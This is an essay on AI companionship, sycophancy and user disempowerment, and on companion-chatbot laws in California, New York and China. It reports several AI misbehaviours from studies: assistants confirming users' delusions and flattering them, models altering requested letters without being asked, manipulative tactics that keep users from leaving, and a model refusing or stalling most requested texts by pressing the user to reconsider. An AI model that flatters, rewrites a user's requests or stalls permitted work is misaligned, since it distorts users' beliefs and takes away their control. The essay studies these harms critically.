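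Elster's idea fits Martin if his friends, who were mostly his wife's, have stopped ringing and he has come to think that people are tiring anyway. Human company is then out of his reach, like the fox's grapes, and ChatGPT is what he has instead. The idea doesn't fit if he still sees his friends on Sundays and likes talking to ChatGPT as well. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* cites a survey in which 21% of people with a romantic AI companion preferred communicating with AI to communicating with a real person. The figure does not separate people who have both kinds of company from those who have given up on human company.

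Using a companion chatbot may itself reduce a user's other options. If evenings with a chatbot displace evenings with people, as Zhang and colleagues suspect, the user's preferences then adjust to the options left. His standard for judging human company may also shift. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) bases the claim in its title on a three-week trial of AI systems that flatter their users. Companions can also change what users believe about AI. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a month with relationship-seeking AI raised people's belief that AI systems really are conscious by 5 points out of 100. A user who approves of a companion because he thinks it cares about him may therefore be relying on a belief that the companion helped to produce.

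Under Nussbaum's approach, what matters in these cases is whether Martin can still form attachments to people, even if he says he doesn't want any. The drawback is that someone else can overrule him. It would also be odd to tell a housebound woman with no visitors that her fondness for a chatbot doesn't count. Judged by Nussbaum's list, the problem is her lack of visitors, which the chatbot did not cause.

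A strong reply to all of this is that human love works the same way. In *Friendship and the Self* (1998), Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett argued that close friends are distinctively open to direction and interpretation by each other, so that each partly forms the other's interests and sense of self. Martin's marriage shaped him in this way for thirty years. He learned from his wife to like choral music and to dislike his brother, and when he judged the marriage a good one, he used standards he had largely acquired in it. If approval never counts when the relationship produced it, his approval of his marriage doesn't count either.

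The reply defeats any general rule against such approval, but it does not show that the two cases are alike. One possible difference is reciprocity. Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, observe that intimacy between people involves recognising another person's interests and adapting one's own desires to them, which an artificial partner does not require. Reciprocity matters a good deal to what a relationship is worth, but less to whether a preference is the person's own, because a listener's lifelong devotion to a dead composer is entirely one-sided and may still be the listener's own.

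Control over the causes of attachment better distinguishes the two relationships. A company can test, say, five versions of a chatbot on two thousand users and keep the one they return to most. Martin's wife influenced him, sometimes on purpose, but she had no comparable way to test and refine her influence. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on people's preferences in single interactions, which is when relationship-seeking replies appeal most. This can create dependence even if no one at the company intends it. A person can also take control of the causes in much the same way, as when a husband cuts his wife off from her friends and then enjoys her devotion.

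The approval should therefore count if it lasts once the person has learned more and gained some distance, and if the person can act on a change of mind. Tactics that discourage leaving fail the first of these tests. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, people who felt manipulated by a reply wanted to quit the app, so their wish to keep talking did not survive understanding what had produced it. Warmth might do better. If Martin learned that OpenAI had tuned the model to sound kind, he could well accept this because nurses are trained to sound kind too. None of these trials told attached users how a company had shaped their companion and then checked whether the attachment lasted, although such a trial would be easy to run.

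Zhao and colleagues' study suggests what a test of distance might look like. People who had gone without their AI assistants for two weeks were surveyed two weeks after getting them back. They reported using them less than the comparison group did and having a greater sense of autonomy (by 0.18 standard deviations). Few of them were companion users. For a companion user, a month away would be more informative if they were asked at the end whether they approved of the relationship as well as whether they missed the companion, because missing it shows only that they are attached.

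Whether someone can act on a change of mind about a chatbot depends on what else they have in their life. If Martin still sees his friends on Sundays, he can try the month without the chatbot, decide to give it up and fill his evenings in other ways. If he has let those friendships lapse, he may approve of the chatbot just as sincerely, but he has nothing to compare it with and nowhere else to spend his evenings, so his approval is much weaker evidence of what he would choose if he had other options.

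## Asking an AI assistant what to think and what to do

Most people who consult an AI assistant want advice or help with a task rather than companionship. They ask whether a rash is serious, whether a boyfriend's text was unkind, or how to word a complaint. With each request, they hand over part of a judgment or an action that they would otherwise have managed alone or with a friend's help. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) made the first large-scale attempt to measure how often such requests put individual agency at risk, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Two of its four authors are from Anthropic, and the other two helped to write the paper that introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment.

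### A public comment on a forest

Sharma and colleagues explain their definition with the example of a person deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. We will call her Ruth and suppose that her council has invited written comments.

An assistant's replies might give Ruth inaccurate beliefs, such as that the site is degraded scrubland when it is a forest with endangered species. Or she might know what grows there and care about it, but a conversation with the assistant might persuade her, through pressure she doesn't notice, that economic needs should override protection. Her value judgment is then no longer her own. Or she might know the site is a forest and want to keep it, but ask the assistant to draft her comment because she is short of time. If she submits a draft that doesn't express her position, her action does not fit her values.

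Situational disempowerment depends on how far a person has moved along any of these three axes (beliefs, value judgments and actions). The definition is neutral about the forest, since an assistant could just as well mislead Ruth into defending scrubland.

The value axis is the hardest to apply. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, so an assistant that substitutes its own judgment, even with good intentions, risks disempowering its user. But people also change their values because someone gives them a good argument. If an assistant makes a fair case for new housing and Ruth changes her mind, it's unclear whether it has displaced her values or helped her find them. Christman's historical condition answers this better than the definition does. Under that condition, her new view is her own if she would keep it after seeing how the conversation had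 steered her.

Sharma and colleagues also don't count losing a skill or deferring to somebody as disempowering in itself. People who rely on GPS and forget how to navigate by the stars can still see the world accurately and act on what they value. The definition concerns what happens to a person, not what she is capable of. Suppose Ruth's assistant always expressed her views perfectly, and she could no longer write a comment herself. That loss would reduce her agency only under the revision test.

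Experiments provide evidence that drafting help can go wrong in both of the ways that concern Ruth's values and actions. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted towards its opinions, both in their text and in the views they reported afterwards. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested whether people would send a letter that did not carry out their decision. In a simulated investment, 360 adults worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending a startup. After the main backer withdrew money, they decided to pull out and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies were scripted, and 60 participants received a letter that only suspended the investment.

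Forty-five of the 60 sent it. They rated the assistant about as low on how much it questioned their decision as people who received the letter they had asked for. Afterwards, 34 of the 45 said they finally intended to suspend, while 11 said they still wanted to cancel. The 34 may have changed their minds before sending the letter or adopted its position afterwards, and Yang's design cannot distinguish the two. Among those who got a proper cancellation letter, 43% also ended up preferring suspension, so many participants were not firmly decided. The money was imaginary and nobody could edit the text directly, so real users might check more carefully.

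Real AI models do alter the letters they are asked to write. Yang had six models discuss the removal of an employee with a simulated executive, who then changed position and asked for a letter or announcement. Of the 197 texts the models delivered, 71 contained changes that the executive had not requested. DeepSeek's model altered 29 of its 44 texts, and in 28 of those it added apology, self-blame or conciliatory wording.

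An assistant that shifts many people's writing in the same direction can reduce their collective influence. If the drafts of 400 residents contained random errors, these would mostly cancel out and the council would still get a fair picture of local opinion. But if most residents used the same assistant and it softened their objections, the council would see milder opposition than really existed. Residents' views would then have less influence on the decision, even though each resident had lost only a little emphasis. This is an extrapolation from business letters, but it assumes only that the assistant drafts in the same way for most residents.

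### Rating 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues used Clio, an Anthropic tool for studying conversations without reading them, on a sample from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded conversations irrelevant to the question, such as routine coding, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on each axis, and wrote short descriptions of what the user and Claude had done. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group. The researchers worked from these summaries, which used illustrative phrases in place of verbatim quotations.

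A transcript seldom shows what a person values or what they did afterwards. The ratings therefore mainly measure *disempowerment potential*, the possibility that a conversation could lead to situational disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a medical consultation. A doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about an illness, so every consultation has the potential to disempower, but it does so only if the doctor acts against what the patient considers their own interest. The researchers counted disempowerment as *actualised* only if the conversation itself contained a sign of it, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

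Anthropic's summary of the paper gives these approximate rates of disempowerment potential:

| Axis | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The three rows are not quite comparable. The rating for beliefs depends mainly on Claude's replies. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic is rated mild, for example, while confirming a delusion is rated severe. The ratings for value judgments and actions depend largely on how much the user leaves to Claude. Someone who regularly asks "what should I do?" about important decisions can be rated moderate on actions even if every answer suits her.

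Severe cases are rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk varies by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one axis (closer to 9.5% in Anthropic's chart), as did roughly 5% each of those on health and those on society and culture. The figure was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of conversations.

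In the belief cases, Claude most often endorsed something the user already suspected, and the user then built larger claims on the endorsement. Outright fabrication was rare. Some users came to believe that relatives and intelligence agencies were stalking them, and received replies such as "CONFIRMED". In the value cases, users asked for verdicts on partners and relatives, and Claude supplied words like "toxic" and "narcissistic". In the action cases, Claude most often wrote complete scripts for messages. In all three kinds of cases, users usually asked for these replies and seldom pushed back.

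Sharma and colleagues found signs of actualised disempowerment in 0.048% of conversations for beliefs, 0.018% for actions and none for value judgments. The number of these conversations is about a tenth of the number with moderate or severe disempowerment potential for beliefs, and about a fiftieth for actions. They regard their figures as a lower bound, because people who regret a decision may never go back and say so. People do often act on what assistants tell them, according to a trial by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) titled *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*.

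The rates are less certain than their precision suggests. When Sharma and colleagues checked Claude's ratings against human ones, over 95% were within one level of severity, but being off by one level on a four-level scale can be a serious error. Claude rated about 13,000 conversations as having moderate potential on actions and only about 250 as having severe potential. If it wrongly moved 1% of the moderate ones up a level, those errors would make up about half of the severe ones. The screening step has the opposite effect, lowering the rates because it misses about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

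The data also come from one company's product, and that company's own model did the rating. Anthropic has since let three outside institutions use the same tool to run their own studies of Claude conversations. The study treats each conversation separately, so it cannot follow a user over time. It also doesn't compare Claude with people. A sister who hears one side of a quarrel may also call the boyfriend toxic, and nobody knows whether she does so more or less often than Claude.

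### Regret and approval

The clearest cases of lost individual agency are those in which users recognised it themselves. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent romantic interests, relatives and former partners messages that Claude drafted or coached. Many regretted it at once, saying things such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Users who said "it wasn't me" were complaining about authorship, because they had learned how their action came about and did not endorse it. Some of the regret may still be the ordinary kind that people also feel when a message they wrote themselves goes badly.

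Most people who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret. In a similar group of about 50, users had acted on their new beliefs by ending relationships, sending confrontational messages or preparing public announcements, and most still held those beliefs.

The same difference appears in users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average on all three axes. The share fell well below average where there were signs that a user had acted against their values or adopted a value judgment that was not theirs, but it stayed above average where a user had adopted a false belief. Approval seems to fall only when people find out that something has gone wrong, and a person with a false belief usually hasn't. However, users who leave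 feedback are not typical, and they had no alternative reply to compare with the one they got.

In the feedback conversations, rates of moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, sharply around June, but stayed below 10%. A shift towards riskier subjects cannot fully explain this, because the rates also rose within those subjects. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months. Users may have become more willing to confide, or different people may have begun leaving feedback. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. Anthropic reports that each generation of its models has been less sycophantic than the last. If both trends are real, changes in what people ask for probably account for much of the rise.

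### How approval can train flattery

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to sacrifice accuracy to agree with or flatter its user. Ordinary training can produce it unintentionally. Companies ask people which of two replies is better and use their answers to train a second model, called a *preference model*, to give higher scores to replies people are likely to prefer. They then train the assistant to produce replies that score highly.

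Suppose that 55% of people prefer a flattering reply to a frank one that is otherwise just as good. In the standard method, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds:

ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2

That is a small gap, but an assistant that always gives the higher-scoring reply will flatter everyone, including the 45% who preferred frankness. Training rarely goes that far, and companies now also train models on written principles, but optimisation can still turn a slight majority preference into uniform behaviour. The raters also judge a reply before they have acted on it, so their ratings cannot reflect later regret.

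Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models favors disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to select the best answers. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the average answer. This model, which Anthropic had trained for honesty as well as helpfulness, therefore does little to cause or correct the problem. Selecting answers by raw user approval would probably favor disempowering replies more strongly.

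The best recent experiments on how sycophancy affects people's judgment are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares 11 leading models with human advisers and finds that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, even when those actions involved deception or harm. The Decoder describes one example, in which someone asked whether it had been all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer on Reddit was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's answer called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

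Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. A single exchange with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and to repair it. In the 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which covered fewer participants, willingness to repair the conflict fell by 28% when people imagined themselves in one and by 10% when they chatted with the AI live, which is closer to ordinary use. An exploratory analysis suggested that one reason for these effects was that the sycophantic replies less often encouraged people to consider the other person's point of view.

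These are stated intentions, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. But the participants were assigned their AI, so the experiments support a causal claim that the Claude conversations cannot. Better information might not lead people to avoid such an AI. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, most people who had a choice picked the sycophantic AI over more balanced ones. They chose it because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

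### An AI that does what people intend

An AI assistant that doesn't flatter people or make mistakes might still reduce their agency. Many researchers treat intent alignment as the standard for safe AI. A system is *intent-aligned* if people would judge its actions consistent with their intentions and goals. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that such a system could leave people with less agency.

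Mitelut and colleagues start from the premise that an AI people consult every day helps shape what they intend. A system that aims to satisfy people's intentions can succeed by achieving what they want, or by shifting what they want towards things that are easier to achieve. A person with a few predictable wishes is easier to satisfy than one who keeps forming new ones. They conclude that a sufficiently capable system will tend to narrow people's choices, even if it never seeks power and nobody designed it to narrow them. They add that people may not notice, because they can still feel in control after losing it.

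They support this with simulations in which truthful, non-coercive AI systems recommended actions to simulated people. Chance biases in the recommendations grew over time. When the systems could also affect people's values, they changed those values drastically, even when their influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. A weak influence can presumably do this if it keeps pushing in the same direction.

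Their remedy is to make the preservation of agency a goal in its own right. The system would estimate how each action affects what people will be able to do later, and would count any loss against the action, however well it satisfied their present intentions. A simplified version of this, not in the paper's own notation, defines a person's agency as the sum of her chances of reaching each goal open to her, if she chose it:

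A = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The system then scores an action by the chance that it achieves her present goal, minus a weight λ times any fall in A.

Suppose Ruth now wants to object effectively to the forest plan. She might later want to win back a bus route or stand for the council. Her assistant can spend a year writing everything for her, or it can coach her to write it herself. The chances below are invented, and those for the bus route and the council assume she acts without the assistant.

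| | Forest objection | Bus route | Council seat | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| After a year of having it written | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| After a year of coaching | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

An assistant that considers only Ruth's present intention will write everything, because that scores 0.9 and coaching scores 0.8. But writing everything also lowers A by 0.3, so with the penalty it scores 0.9 − 0.3λ, while coaching still scores 0.8. Coaching scores higher if λ is greater than a third.

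Somebody has to choose λ and estimate the chances, and Mitelut and colleagues think that AI systems, not humans, must increasingly do this. This is the least comfortable part of their proposal, because an assistant that refuses Ruth's request to protect her future agency overrules her now. Yang's experiments suggest what this might be like. In the employee scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to deliver 41 of 45 requested texts, usually because it asked the executive to explain or reconsider first. Even a polite check can deter people from acting. When the scripted assistant asked participants whether they wanted to hear its view before it wrote the cancellation letter, the share who sent a letter fell from 88% to 61%.

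The argument is also weaker for today's assistants than its title implies. Training encourages a system to change what people want only if it rewards their satisfaction over a long period. Training on ratings of single replies encourages this less, though an assistant trained that way may still narrow what people want by accident.

### What people gain by delegating

Ruth might reply that she wants to save the forest and have her evenings free, rather than to get better at writing planning objections. If the assistant gives her both, she has more agency than before. On this view, delegation frees people to pursue goals they care about more.

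We can express this objection with the sum A. If Ruth keeps the assistant, it can help with the bus route and the council too, and her chances after a year of delegation might be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. A is then 2.3, higher than in any row of the table. Whether delegation has raised or lowered her agency depends on whether abilities that she has only with the assistant count as hers. People count what they can do with a car or glasses, but a company owns Ruth's assistant and can change it, raise its price or withdraw it, as OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. If she lost the assistant, A would fall to 1.3. Both figures describe her accurately, and the gap between them matters more the harder the assistant would be to replace.

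Many regular chatbot users feel more able to shape their own lives. This was the most common experience in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which studied 51 daily users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. People described getting tasks done, thinking more clearly, managing their feelings and handling relationships better. Valerie, who works in budgeting in Singapore, used the time she saved to take two-hour lunches with colleagues, much as the delegation objection predicts. Rhonda, an American business owner, credited a chatbot with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult. When it later failed to produce an investor presentation it had repeatedly promised, she made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot.

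Some of the same people worried about what they were losing. Travis, who valued the help with data analysis, noticed he wanted to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and feared that he was "getting dumb". Valerie did not want to become too reliant on AI. Although people felt that their individual agency had grown, few felt more able to influence society, and Elsa, a German actor and writer, described feeling powerless over how AI would change it.

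Beacock and colleagues distinguish perceived agency from its material effects and measure only the perception. They recruited people who already used chatbots every day, which excluded anyone who had tried one and given it up. Several of the researchers also work at Google, which sells a chatbot. Even so, it is hard to dismiss Rhonda's escape from the cult as only a perception of agency.

The people who reported the largest gains tended to lead unpredictable lives with little support. Angela, who juggled several jobs after losing a parent, relied on a chatbot as her trainer, nutritionist and adviser. In the Claude conversations, signs of vulnerability such as a crisis or isolation were associated with higher disempowerment potential and more signs of actual disempowerment. The people who benefit most from an assistant may therefore also be the most at risk of harm from it. A rule that steered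 them away from AI advice would protect some of them but leave others without any advice.

### What people would keep for themselves

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 American adults how much of each of 45 tasks, in nine areas of life, they would want an AI to do if it could do the task completely. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task), answers averaged 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication, and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Respondents chose to hand over the entire task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%. For mental health and emotional support, they chose none in 32%.

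Wheeler and colleagues found that trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of wanting to delegate to it. People who worried that automation would make their life less fulfilling wanted to delegate less. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference once the researchers had adjusted for other factors. The fulfilment result fits a distinction between chores and activities that people value doing, but the effect was small.

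Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. Some answers fit this well. One participant, for example, wanted an AI to arrange appointments but ask for approval before confirming them. But participants explicitly asked to keep review, approval or a final decision in only 9% of the written answers. They asked for help or collaboration, which may imply some control, in two-thirds of the answers, and for the AI to do the task itself in 48%. The situations were also hypothetical, and most participants already liked AI.

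Survey respondents least wanted to hand over emotional support to AI, yet Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which users let Claude decide whether they should leave a partner. The respondents and these users may be different people. Or someone who would never delegate such a decision in one step may hand it over gradually, by asking one small question after another. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using single transcripts and one-off surveys.

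If people do not reliably ask to keep control, how much they keep depends largely on what assistants do without being asked. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scores assistants on whether they ask clarifying questions, avoid manipulating the user's values, correct misinformation, leave important decisions to the user, encourage learning, and maintain social boundaries. Language models write the simulated users' messages and grade the replies, which makes thousands of tests possible.

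The assistants of 2025 showed low to moderate support for agency, and more capable models did not consistently do better. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so an overall score can hide the failing that matters most to someone in Ruth's position. The six aims also conflict with one another and with what users want. An assistant that encourages learning will annoy a user who only wants the form filled in, and one that asks a clarifying question before every draft causes a delay like the one in Yang's experiment. The scores are based on replies to simulated users. Researchers would need a trial that followed real users for months to find out whether people with a higher-scoring assistant regret fewer messages or keep more of their skills.

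## Laws that limit companion chatbots

Martin, the widower who talks to ChatGPT every evening, has no say over which versions of it OpenAI offers or how long each stays available. Legislatures and regulators can overrule a company on such matters, and several have begun to. When they do, a society uses its agency to limit what companies may offer, which also limits what people like Martin can choose.

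### California's SB 243 and China's Measures

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 243 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as one that can give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). The definition excludes customer-service bots, most video-game characters and simple voice assistants. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold for companionship.

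In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction services, which took effect on 15 July. The Measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. Office assistants and homework tools are exempt. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the Measures probably don't extend to providers outside China.

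| | SB 243, as it took effect | China's Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Every user | The company must disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person would be misled | The company must disclose that the service is an AI, give a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and stop when the user asks to leave |
| Minors | If the company knows a user is a minor, it must suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual content | No virtual partners or relatives; other companions need a parent's consent for under-14s |
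| A user at risk of suicide | The company must refer the user to a crisis service | The company must step in and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Regulators can stop a service and fine the company up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

Reports differ on when the two-hour reminder applies. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* describes it as applying only to users who seem over-reliant or addicted, but in the full Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), it applies to all continuous use.

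The two laws differ most in how they treat adults. SB 243 requires companies to give adults information and, in a crisis, the number of a crisis line. The Measures also forbid companies to indulge users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or to make replacing social contact a goal of the service. The same article bans content that violates "socialist core values", so the state's aims go well beyond the user's welfare. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), a comparison based on the Chinese draft, concludes that American law lets users decide what their relationships with chatbots are like, except in extreme cases such as suicide, while China treats users as vulnerable and regulates actively. This is still a fair description of the rules for adults, but American states have since adopted much stricter rules for children.

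Chinese companies reacted quickly to the Measures. Sixth Tone reports that Tencent removed the companion service from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June, and that ByteDance and Alibaba discontinued the companion features of Doubao and Qianwen on the day the Measures took effect. Alibaba closed Qianwen's features immediately, while ByteDance gave Doubao's users three months to move their data to a sister app. Other apps gained users and began checking identity documents. The Measures ban virtual partners only for minors, but adults lost these features too. Perhaps the companies found it cheaper to drop a minor service than to carry out the safety assessments and age checks.

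The effect of SB 243 is harder to isolate. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, before Newsom signed the law. In October, Character.AI, which bereaved parents had sued, announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. Lawsuits may have influenced both companies at least as much as the law did. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, which will give researchers their first regular measure of that part of the law.

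### Stricter limits for children

Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI, whose chatbot had given him tips, supported the bill (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

The text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) limits a child by default to one hour per session and two hours a day with a company's companion chatbots. The default settings also prevent the chatbot from carrying memories between conversations or sending push notifications, and only a parent with a linked account can change these defaults. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from claiming to be conscious, simulating romantic interest, flattering a child excessively or discouraging breaks. Prosecutors can seek up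 to $15,000 per affected child for an intentional violation.

Adam's Law deletes SB 243's duties to known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties that replace them do not start until 1 July. On a literal reading, California will not require break reminders for children in the first half of 2027, although companies have little reason to remove a feature they will need again in July.

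New York went further on 28 October 2026 with a law that bans a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for under-18s from 1 January 2027. A chatbot may not suggest to a child that it has feelings or a personal relationship with them. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* also lists bans on "personal opinions" and on flattery, which the law does not define. Companies must apply the rules to anyone they haven't confirmed is an adult, and a violation can cost up to $25,000, according to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*.

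*NY Bars AI Chatbots From Using Emotional Tactics With Kids* (Atkins, 2026) reports that business groups immediately called the New York law unconstitutionally vague and too broad. American courts could uphold the law or strike it down. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, because games are protected speech. In 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. Also in 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. States can also act without special chatbot laws. *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (Associated Press, 2026) mentions eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws.

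Limits for children also affect adults. Under Adam's Law, a company must determine each user's age or apply the child settings until it knows the user is an adult. On a phone, the operating system will tell the company the user's age bracket, so Martin might notice nothing. In a browser, he may have to prove his age. Eichen and Leong explain that the state's proposed rules would accept an age estimate from a facial scan, a government document or a cryptographic check, but not his own statement that he is sixty.

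### Mill, Feinberg and three users

*Paternalism* is interference with a person's choices for that person's own good. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. For the adult's own good, it may only warn him, argue with him or plead with him. Mill excluded children from this principle. He also allowed someone to seize a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky and the man knows it, Mill thought he should be free to cross.

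Joel Feinberg developed the bridge example into a theory in *Harm to Self* (1986). Under his *soft paternalism*, the state may stop people from harming themselves only if their choice is not voluntary enough, or temporarily while it finds out whether it is. Ignorance, manipulation, immaturity and severe distress all make a choice less voluntary. The greater the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice must be, so a choice that risks death must meet a higher standard than one that risks a wasted evening. A *hard paternalist* would overrule even a fully voluntary choice if it was bad enough for the person.

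Mill and Feinberg agree that adults may step in when an eleven-year-old has a virtual boyfriend, but they leave open which adults. China bans virtual partners for all minors, whatever their parents think, while California leaves the time limits to parents. Feinberg's theory also implies that a limit should loosen as a child grows up. A seventeen-year-old girl may understand her companion chatbot as well as most adults do, yet Adam's Law gives her the same two hours a day as an eleven-year-old. If she is estranged from her parents and has no linked account, nobody can change that limit until she turns eighteen.

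Suppose a 34-year-old woman who has just lost her job and her flat tells a companion chatbot that she wants to die. Mill made an exception for people too agitated to reflect, and Feinberg's theory allows temporary intervention. California's referral requirement hardly needs either argument, because a referral takes no option away from her. China's requirement to call an emergency contact does need justifying. The call could save her life, but the contact might be a former husband she fears, and people who expect such a call may stop confiding.

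The Measures give special protection to children and the elderly. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) argues that this is too narrow and that a person's mental state should count as well. That fits Feinberg better than an age limit does, since distress can make a choice less voluntary at any age. But a company can judge an adult's mental state only by monitoring every user's private conversations for signs of it.

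Martin is the hard case because he knows that ChatGPT is a program, enjoys his evenings with it and would defend them to anyone. Mill would let society warn him but do nothing more. Feinberg would first ask how voluntary the choice is, which depends on whether Martin has been misled or has merely adapted to having no other company. Loneliness alone cannot make the choice involuntary, because the state could then overrule most of what lonely people do. If the choice is voluntary enough, only a hard paternalist could justify taking the companion away.

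Most of these laws, however, regulate the company rather than the user, and Mill was less sure that sellers should be left free. He thought people must be free to gamble, but could not decide whether they must also be free to keep a gambling house, because the keeper profits from encouraging what may ruin his customers. A company that profits from longer conversations is in a similar position. Banning manipulative replies when users say goodbye restricts the company's methods without taking away anything Martin wants, whereas closing the service restricts him as much as the company.

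### Two people and one book

Laws also reflect what people want for one another. Amartya Sen showed in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that such wishes can bring two widely accepted principles into conflict. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes, and two men, usually called Prude and Lewd, who could read it. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would rather Prude had to.

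| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | 1st | 3rd |
| Prude reads it | 2nd | 1st |
| Lewd reads it | 3rd | 2nd |

One principle is that each man should decide about his own reading. If the choice is between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, Prude's view should prevail, so nobody reading it is better. If the choice is between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, Lewd's view should prevail, so Lewd reading it is better. The other principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, it is better. Both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it. The three judgments form a circle:

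Lewd reads > nobody reads > Prude reads > Lewd reads

Whichever outcome society picks, another is better. Sen proved that no rule for choosing among outcomes can always find a best one if it accepts every possible set of preferences, follows unanimous preferences and gives at least two people the final say over one private matter each.

The circle arises only because each man cares what the other reads, so the result does not show that private choice is unworkable. The proof also does not determine which principle should give way. Sen thought that unanimous preferences should sometimes yield when they concern other people's private lives. Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights don't rank outcomes. They remove some decisions from society, which then chooses among the remaining options. Under Nozick's approach, Lewd reads the book and Prude does not, although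 both would have preferred Prude to read it.

Many voters may find it sad or distasteful that Martin, a widower, spends his evenings with a chatbot. That is a preference about his private life, like Prude's preference about what Lewd reads. Sen's theorem neither justifies a ban on the chatbot nor proves that voters may not impose one, but it does show that even wide agreement on a ban would not reconcile it with Martin's right to decide. Voters have a different kind of argument if his use of a companion changes the options available to other people.

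### Wanting a limit for everyone

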